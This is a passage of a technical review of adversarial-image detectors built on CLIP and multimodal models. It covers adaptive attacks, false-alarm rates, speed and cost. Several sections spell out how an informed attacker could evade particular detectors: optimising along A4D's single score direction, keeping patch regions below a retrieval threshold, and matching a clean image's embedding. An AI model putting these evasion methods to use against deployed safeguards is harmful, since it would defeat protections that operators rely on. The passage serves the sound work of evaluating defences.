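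Vashagh and Razavi-Far conclude that the detector retains substantial discriminative ability. The ROC-AUC results support this, but the paper doesn't report how many of these attacks the detector would catch at a false-positive rate of, say, 5%.

### Multi-Shield when the attacker also targets CLIP

An informed attacker who wants to get a wrong label past Multi-Shield has to make CLIP and the classifier agree on it, which means adding the constraint R(x′) = 0 to the usual attack. Villani and colleagues write this constraint as R(x′) < 0, but their rejection score R is an absolute value and can't be negative.

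Against an adaptive version of AutoAttack at 8/255, Multi-Shield with the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier labelled 20.0% of the attacked images correctly, rejected 0.4% and mislabelled the other 79.6%. It mislabelled only 8.2% when the attack did not take CLIP into account.

Under the informed attack, Multi-Shield helps only slightly when the classifier has already had robust training. The share of images labelled correctly or rejected rises by an average of 3.3 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 on ImageNet, compared with the classifier alone under an ordinary attack. On ImageNet, that gain is smaller than the 7.7-point drop in clean accuracy from adding Multi-Shield, so an operator who expects informed attackers would need another reason to use it.

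### Three detectors without an informed test

Krakover and colleagues aimed all their attacks at the classifier. Their detector, A4D, would be easy to include in a joint objective, because its ten prompts reduce to a single direction. With z for the image's embedding, tⱼ for the embedding of prompt j (both of length 1), μⱼ and σⱼ for that prompt's clean average and standard deviation, and vⱼ for its weight, the score is

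s = Σⱼ vⱼ (z · tⱼ − μⱼ) / σⱼ = z · w − b,

where w = Σⱼ vⱼ tⱼ / σⱼ and b is a constant. The attacker therefore has to keep the embedding from moving along one fixed vector w while changing the classifier's label. The prompts are in the paper and CLIP is public. Only the 200 clean images that determine the averages and weights are missing, and another sample of similar images would probably give nearly the same w. Having ten prompts instead of one adds little difficulty for somebody who knows them.

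Kazoom and colleagues write that their patch detector can recognise "adaptive adversarial artifacts designed to evade simpler defenses", but they don't optimise a patch against it. The retrieval step looks like its weak point. It supplies examples only if some region of the image has a similarity of at least 0.77 to a stored entry. An attacker could design a patch that fools the classifier while keeping every region below that value:

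maximise L(x′, y) subject to cos(E(Cₖ), E_d) < 0.77 for every region Cₖ and stored entry d,

where E(Cₖ) is the region's CLIP embedding and E_d is a stored embedding. The generative model would then have to judge the image without examples, and even Gemini 2.0 did little better than chance in that situation. A patch has no pixel budget, so the attacker has plenty of room to search. The attacker doesn't know the database, but could build a similar one from published patches.

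The closest PIP has come to an adaptive test is on the Attack-Bard images, which weren't designed to evade it. Since attention depends smoothly on the pixels, an attacker with the model's weights can add the score of PIP's classifier to the loss as a penalty. The defender could keep the probe question secret, but the attacker might then train copies of PIP for many yes-or-no questions and find an image that passes all of them. Zhang and colleagues didn't test whether evading the classifier for one question helps an attacker evade the classifiers for others.

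Each of these attacks needs its own loss function and some debugging, work that coding agents might eventually take over.

### How fragile the multimodal models are

A detector built on CLIP inherits CLIP's weaknesses. Xu and Sun's review of eight papers on making CLIP robust, *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), cites a 2023 finding that a perturbation of at most 1/255 can make CLIP's prediction wrong. That is the smallest change an ordinary digital image can store. In Villani and colleagues' tests, an attack on CLIP alone at 8/255 reduced its accuracy to 0%.

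Part of the problem may be that CLIP's text embeddings for different classes lie close together. One of the methods in the review builds on the observation that attacks shrink the margin most easily between similar classes. An attacker facing Multi-Shield can exploit this by choosing a wrong label that resembles the right one, such as another breed of dog.

Adversarial training makes CLIP more robust, but it can destroy the model's ability to classify images it has not trained on. Xu and Sun describe an experiment in which standard adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet improved robustness there, but accuracy on 15 other datasets collapsed. Later methods preserve more of this ability by training CLIP to match attacked images with the correct text, or by keeping its outputs close to those of the original model.

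A more robust CLIP would be a better check for Multi-Shield, but it could weaken A4D, which works only if a faint perturbation moves the embedding. Robust training teaches the encoder to ignore such perturbations. An operator who upgrades the encoder therefore has to test the detector again.

Generative multimodal models usually process images through an encoder of the same kind. In *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks*, Cui, Aparcedo and colleagues (2024) found that these models were generally not robust, but that text in the prompt could help. On ScienceQA, a set of school-science questions, attacks reduced the multimodal models' performance by only 8.10%, compared with 99.73% for the corresponding vision models. Classification also improved when the prompt asked whether particular objects were present.

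The ScienceQA result is only partly encouraging, because an attack on the image leaves the question intact, and a model can sometimes work out the answer from the question and choices alone. Running the same questions without images would show how much of the resistance comes from the text. A detector's prompt, such as "Is this image attacked?", contains no information about the scene, so the model has less text to rely on. Putting the classifier's label into the prompt ("Is there a stop sign?") would be closer to what Cui and colleagues found useful.

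*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, from June 2026, reports that models with the original CLIP encoder are still severely vulnerable at 8/255, and that two earlier robust versions of CLIP give only limited protection. The paper also describes a better approach, which starts with encoders adversarially pretrained at large scale on images and text, then trains the whole multimodal model around them. Compared with plugging a robust encoder into an existing model, this raised question-answering accuracy under strong attacks by an average of 11.7% and added 28 points on CIDEr, a score for how closely a caption matches those written by people. These tests covered answers and captions, so they don't show how well such a model would detect attacks.

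### When the target and the detector share an encoder

In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's experiments, the same frozen CLIP model is both the target and the source of the detector's features. Both depend on the embedding z = f(x), where f is the image encoder. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a clean photograph c of another class and trying to

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − f(c)‖² subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε.

Suppose x shows a dog and c shows a cat. If the distance reached zero, the attacked dog picture and the clean cat picture would have the same embedding, so no test that uses only z could tell them apart. CLIP would classify the attacked picture as "cat", and its similarities to all 70 prompts, its A4D score and its GeoDetect distances to clean embeddings would be those of a normal cat photograph.

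In practice the attacker can only get close, and how close depends on the budget. But the attacker has many pixel changes to choose from. CLIP's ViT-B/16 encoder reduces 150,528 pixel values to 512 numbers, so very different changes to an image can have almost the same effect on its embedding.

Zhang and colleagues used a standard attack on a multimodal model's image encoder, pushing its output as far as possible from its output for the original image. PIP detected every one of these attacks. Pulling the output towards that of another normal image might be much harder to detect. The attacker often needs only the encoder for this, and Zhang and colleagues point out that an encoder such as CLIP is easier to obtain than the language model that uses its output.

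Response profiles are partly protected because two of their features also use altered copies of the image. An adversarial image whose embedding matches that of a clean cat image might stop matching after a slight blur. The attacker therefore has to match the copies' embeddings too, by minimising the sum of all the distances. This makes the attack harder, though Vashagh and Razavi-Far don't report by how much.

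### Does a second, different model raise the cost?

Villani and colleagues accept that an informed attacker can beat Multi-Shield. They argue that it is still worth having because an attack takes more effort when one perturbation has to fool two models at once.

A linear example shows why this could be true. The classifier from the first section has 3,072 weights of size 0.01, and a budget of 8/255 shifts its score by 0.96. If a second linear model has weights of the same size and the same signs, one perturbation shifts both scores by 0.96, so the second model adds no protection. If the signs agree for only half the pixel values, changing any of the other values helps the attacker against one model but hurts against the other. The attacker can then shift both scores by only about 0.48 each, and needs a budget of 16/255 to shift both by 0.96. But if a shift of 0.48 is enough to cross both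 decision boundaries, the original budget still suffices.

The second model should therefore differ as much as possible from the first, and neither should be fragile. Villani and colleagues' results on four further datasets are consistent with the need for different models. The table shows the share of images that Multi-Shield labelled correctly or rejected under the informed attack. Without Multi-Shield, these classifiers scored at most 1.1% under an ordinary attack.

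| Dataset | ResNet-50 | WideResNet-50-2 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 71.3% | 67.3% | 39.2% |
| Food-101 | 74.4% | 65.4% | 27.9% |
| Oxford-IIIT Pets | 28.4% | 22.2% | 18.4% |
| STL-10 | 61.2% | 51.5% | 17.2% |

ViT-B/16 does worst on every dataset. It is a vision transformer, like the CLIP encoders the paper names, while the two ResNets process images differently. This similarity may have made it easier for the attacker to find perturbations that work on both ViT-B/16 and CLIP.

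The high scores are also suspicious. At 8/255, an attack on the classifier alone almost always works, and CLIP can fail at 1/255. If combining the two models only halved the effective budget, as in the linear example, far fewer than 71% of the Caltech-101 images should survive. The attack may have been too weak. The paper gives the constraint that AutoAttack had to satisfy but not the loss that enforced it. A good loss is hard to write because the classifier's raw scores can differ by several units and CLIP's similarities by only a few hundredths. If the loss adds them without rescaling, the attack barely optimizes against CLIP.

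A stronger test would fix a wrong label t in advance and minimise the larger of two gaps:

max( maxᵢ Fᵢ(x′) − F_t(x′), c · [maxᵢ h(x′, Pᵢ) − h(x′, P_t)] ),

where F gives the classifier's raw scores, h is the similarity to each class prompt and c puts the two on a similar scale. The value is zero when both models choose t. The attacker would repeat this for every wrong label, or for the most similar ones if there are many classes, and keep any success.

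To support the claim that the second model makes attacks harder, researchers would have to run an attack of this strength at many perturbation budgets and report how much larger the perturbation must be with the second model than without it. Villani and colleagues plot results for a range of budgets, but only for the attack that ignores CLIP. A figure like Carlini and Wagner's 13% increase on MNIST would answer the question for a particular detector. For attackers who can only send queries, the equivalent measure would be the number of extra queries they need.

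The comparison should include a pair of ordinary classifiers with different architectures. If attacking that pair is as hard as attacking a classifier paired with CLIP, the benefit comes from having any second model, and the operator could choose a smaller one. The comparison should also include an attacker who knows that the second model is some version of CLIP but not which one. Keeping the version secret takes no extra work for the defender, but it helps only if perturbations made for one version often fail on the others.

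## False alarms, speed and cost of running a detector

Most images that a deployed detector receives are clean, but published tests often contain as many attacked images as clean ones. A detector can therefore do very well on these tests even if most of its alarms in deployment are false.

### Why most alarms can be false

On CIFAR-10 images attacked with PGD, Vashagh and Razavi-Far's response-profile detector has a ROC-AUC of 98.7%. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, it catches 92.85% of attacks. Suppose a service receives one million images, of which 1,000 are adversarial:

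- The detector catches 1,000 × 0.9285, or about 929 attacks.
- It wrongly flags 999,000 × 0.05 = 49,950 clean images.
- Only 929 of the 50,879 alarms, or about 1.8%, are real.

Someone would have to look at about 55 images to find one attack. In a test set that was half adversarial, 95% of the alarms would be real at the same threshold. If π is the share of adversarial images, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are real (the precision) is

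πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

ROC-AUC depends on d and f at every threshold but not on π, so it is the same however rare attacks are.

A stricter threshold helps a lot, but it also misses more attacks. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations* (2018) reports that lowering one detector's false-positive rate from 15.16% to 3% reduced the share of adversarial images it caught from 62.04% to 28.64%. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give no detection rate for a false-positive rate of 0.1%, so the last column below assumes 50%:

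| Adversarial images | Real alarms at 5% false positives, 92.85% detection | Real alarms at 0.1% false positives, 50% detection (assumed) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15.8% | 83.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 33.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2% | 4.8% |

In the middle row, the stricter threshold reduces false alarms to 999 but lets half of the attacks through. Even if the detector still caught 92.85% of attacks, only 48% of its alarms would be real.

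Computer-security researchers have known about this problem for decades. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small network that produces a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if a system caught every intrusion, its false-positive rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected staff would soon learn to ignore all the alarms.

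Combining detectors can increase false alarms. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares an ensemble with a single detector of AI-generated images. The ensemble's false-positive rate was 9.4 times higher. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of the single detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% of the ensemble's.

Whether a low precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a check costs 10 cents, finding one attack in 55 alarms costs about $5.50, which is cheap if a missed attack leads to a large fraud. The same precision would be intolerable if each alarm made a car brake. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) suggests checking only high-value decisions, where attacks should be more common. For example, a bank could check photographs of identity documents but not profile pictures.

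### Measuring a very low false-positive rate

A false-positive rate of 0.1% is hard to measure with the usual test sets. The percentages that Vashagh and Razavi-Far report are consistent with a test set of 2,000 clean and 2,000 attacked images. If the set was that size, a threshold chosen to give a 0.1% rate would depend on the two clean images that the detector scored as most suspicious, and another sample could give a very different threshold. To be 95% sure that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator needs to test about 3,000 clean images with no false alarms.

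Kazoom and colleagues' ImageNet test of their patch detector included only 200 clean images. Even if the detector raised no false alarms on those, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms per million clean images. Their best accuracy, 99.25%, therefore doesn't show whether the detector would be usable where patches are rare.

### Milliseconds or seconds

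Vashagh and Razavi-Far timed several detectors on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor, with one CIFAR-10 image at a time. The last column multiplies their times by a million:

| Detector | Time per image | Time for one million images |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence check | 5.9 ms | 1.6 hours |
| GeoDetect, nearest neighbours | 6.0 ms | 1.7 hours |
| Response profiles, one view | 12.8 ms | 3.6 hours |
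| Response profiles, four views | 29.3 ms | 8.1 hours |

These times include running CLIP's image encoder. If CLIP is also the classifier, the encoder has to run anyway, so the confidence check adds almost no time. An operator protecting a separate classifier has to run the encoder in addition to that classifier.

The four-view version processes the original image and three altered copies. Leaving out the copies saves about 16 ms but removes the stability features. In the ablation, a detector without these features caught 86.55% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate, so it missed almost twice as many as the full version.

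Krakover and colleagues' detector, A4D, took 9.1 ms per image on an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card. They processed images in batches of 64, so an image processed alone could take longer. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) lists times of 5 to 152 ms for six older detectors, so using CLIP doesn't necessarily make detection slow.

Generative models are much slower. Kazoom and colleagues report 1.97 to 2.25 seconds per image for their four models. By these figures, the slowest model, Gemini 2.0, takes about 77 times as long as the four-view detector. The times may include a lot of overhead, though, because JPEG compression took 0.92 seconds in the same comparison and usually takes milliseconds for an ordinary photograph.

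### What a vehicle could afford

Aldeen and colleagues limited their second check of traffic signs to the last seven metres before the sign because accuracy dropped at greater distances. GPT-4V took about 4.5 seconds to answer, mostly because of the network connection. At 50 km/h, a car covers seven metres in half a second and more than 60 metres in 4.5 seconds. The car would have to drive at less than 6 km/h to get the answer before passing the sign.

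Running the model in the car was even slower. LLaVA-7B took about five minutes per image on a ZED Box, a small computer for robots, and LLaVA-13B took more than 30 minutes on a Raspberry Pi. These results are from 2024, and newer models and hardware should be faster. But even the shorter delay from running the model outside the car would have to fall by a factor of nine to match the half second available at 50 km/h, and that would still leave no time to brake.

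A camera that records 30 frames a second leaves 33 ms to process each one. The four-view response-profile detector would just fit within that limit, but only on an A100 running nothing else. Even a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 108 of the 108,000 frames recorded in an hour of driving. Requiring several suspicious frames in a row before raising an alarm would reduce false alarms, although neighbouring frames look alike and often produce the same error.

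A vehicle could more easily run a fast check while driving and a slow one afterwards. In the slow check, a generative model could examine stored pictures of suspicious signs and help remove fake signs from a shared map. This would not protect the first car to pass a fake sign.

### What a content filter could afford

Content filtering can often tolerate a delay of a few seconds, so price matters more than speed. Fazlija and colleagues' cost estimate for GPT-4o comes to about $1,650 per million images. A service that checks a million images a day would pay roughly $600,000 a year. Kazoom and colleagues' method would probably cost several times as much per image with the same model, because each prompt also contains example pictures.

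Text is cheaper to screen. *Escalate or Close* (2026) gives prices of $25.59 to $168.35 per million short web requests screened with three language models. The fast image detectors are cheaper still if the operator has suitable hardware. The four-view detector can process a million images in eight hours on an A100, which would cost $16 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

At TikTok, where users upload hundreds of millions of videos a day, running a multimodal model on every video was too expensive. *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage filter for harmful videos. A cheap router compares each new video with a collection of known high-risk ones and excludes 97.5% of the traffic from further checks. A fine-tuned version of LLaVA then examines the rest. Running this system costs 1.5% as much as running the multimodal model on every video.

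The second stage also provides an adjustable threshold, which a written "yes" or "no" does not. Before choosing its answer, the model computes a raw score for each possible word. If ℓ_Y is the score for "yes" and ℓ_N the score for "no", the system uses

p = exp(ℓ_Y) / (exp(ℓ_Y) + exp(ℓ_N))

as its measure of risk. An adversarial-image detector could do the same if the model's provider makes these scores available.

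### What two-stage screening lets through

Suppose a second model checks the 50,879 images flagged by the response-profile detector, and assume it confirms 90% of the real attacks and 2% of the clean images. The system then raises 836 real alarms and 999 false ones, so 46% of its alarms are real, compared with 1.8% for the detector alone. It misses 164 attacks, 71 at the first stage and 93 at the second.

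If the second model takes 2.25 seconds, the average time per image is

29 ms + 0.051 × 2,250 ms ≈ 144 ms.

At the GPT-4o price above, the second stage would cost about $84 per million incoming images instead of $1,650. *CT0* (2026), which covers two-stage systems for security texts, gives a general rule that screening saves time if the first stage forwards less than 1 − c₁/c₂ of the cases, where c₁ and c₂ are the times taken by the first and second stages. Here that limit is almost 99%, so screening would save time even if the first stage forwarded half of all images.

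But the second model may not be able to detect faint noise in the images it receives, since there is little evidence that a prompted generative model can do this. It might clear nearly all the images, including the attacks. Two-stage screening makes more sense for visible patches, provided the first stage rarely misses one. The two stages may also make the same mistakes. The clean images forwarded to the second model resemble attacks closely enough for the first detector to flag them, so the second model could wrongly confirm more than 2% of them.

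*Escalate or Close* measured how many attacks a system can miss when a lightweight first stage forwards only the most suspicious 20% of web requests to a larger model. One test used traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside a website's own folder. The first stages had not been trained on this kind of attack. The larger model alone caught 99% of them. The system caught 79% with a small language model as the first stage, but only 19% with a simpler model based on short sequences of text.

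A set of rules that used no attack data did better on traversal attacks, and the system caught 97% of them. But the system caught only 29% of recent attacks that bypass a login, because the rules gave most of them a suspicion score of zero, the same score they gave most harmless requests. These results are for text, but a first stage for images could have similar blind spots. For instance, A4D as a first stage would forward few of the Carlini-Wagner images that barely change its score.

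An attacker can exploit the screening itself. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) showed that altered inputs can make a cascade of language models call its stronger model unnecessarily, which raises costs, or stop early without calling it.

The usual tests may not count harmful items that the first stage wrongly clears. Wang and colleagues evaluated their multimodal model on 50,000 videos that the router had sent to it, so its ROC-AUC of about 88% doesn't account for harmful videos that the router had removed. They acknowledge that the router can cause missed detections. Checking a random sample of cleared items could find some of these misses, but the sample would have to be very large, because in the example above only about one in 13,000 cleared images is adversarial. Adding known attacks to the incoming images would take fewer checks, but it wouldn't show how the system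 handles unknown attacks.

The operator must also decide which cases are doubtful enough to forward to human reviewers. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a separate model that estimates when a language model's moderation verdict is unreliable. On a dataset with images and text, it reduced the number of GPT-4o verdicts sent to reviewers from 73 to 38 and the expected total cost from $42 to $29. That total includes the cost of errors, so the saving doesn't come just from reviewing fewer cases.

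### Unusual but clean images

A threshold can produce more false alarms than planned even when conditions stay the same. *PASA* (2024) set detectors' thresholds to give false-positive rates of 1%, 5% and 10% on validation images, then measured the rates again on test images because they were very unlikely to match exactly. Using photographs from a new source can change the rate greatly. PIP's false-positive rate was ten times higher on ImageNet than on COCO.

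A small group of unusual images can cause most of the false alarms. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of ordinary clean images but 30% of foggy or badly compressed ones, which make up 2% of the clean traffic. Of 999,000 clean images, it would flag about 980 ordinary ones and 6,000 unusual ones. The overall false-positive rate would be about seven times the planned rate. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect in another field, where precision depended as much on the mix of harmless cases as on how rare the attacks were.

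A4D could be especially prone to this problem. Its prompt "An image with noise" also describes a grainy photograph taken at night. Krakover and colleagues cite earlier work in which ordinary noise also changed the length of CLIP's embeddings. If A4D's clean reference images were all taken in daylight, it could wrongly flag night photographs as adversarial.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) recommended testing defences on images with ordinary damage. *Provable Adversarial Detection* reports one such test, with 96.43% accuracy under random (Gaussian) noise. That is encouraging, but the result covers only one kind of damage, and the test collection also has blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression. If half of the test images were attacked, the precision and recall imply that the detector flagged about 3% of clean images,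 which would mean about 30,000 false alarms per million.

Because attacks are rare, an operator can watch for drift by tracking the share of images flagged, without labelling every image. In the first example, the detector flags 5.09% of all images, almost the same as its 5% false-positive rate. A sudden rise in that share therefore usually means the clean images have changed. It could also mean a wave of attacks, so the operator should look at a sample before raising the threshold.

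### Hosted models that change

An operator who downloads CLIP can keep the same weights for years. With a hosted model, the provider can change the model or its image-resizing software after the operator has chosen a prompt and a threshold. No published study appears to have tracked how the false-positive rate of a hosted model used to detect adversarial images changes over time.

GPT-4V's answers can vary even within one study. Aldeen and colleagues sent it the same images from two devices and got accuracies of 77.27% and 74.24%, which fits a difference of two answers out of 66. The device shouldn't matter, because the model ran on OpenAI's servers. Random variation between answers or an update to the model could explain such a small difference.

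An operator can test for changes by regularly sending the model the same clean and attacked images. With 1,000 clean images, an increase in the false-positive rate from 1% to 2% would mean about 20 false alarms instead of 10, which is usually enough to notice. With 100 images, the same increase would mean two instead of one, which could easily be chance. At the GPT-4o price above, each run with 1,000 images would cost less than $2.

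An operator who runs an open model avoids unannounced changes to the model but gives up some accuracy. In Kazoom and colleagues' timing comparison, the open model UI-TARS-72B-DPO reached 95% accuracy, compared with 98% for Gemini 2.0, and was slightly faster. The operator must still set a new threshold when the images change, but can rule out a model change as the cause of a sudden rise in alarms.
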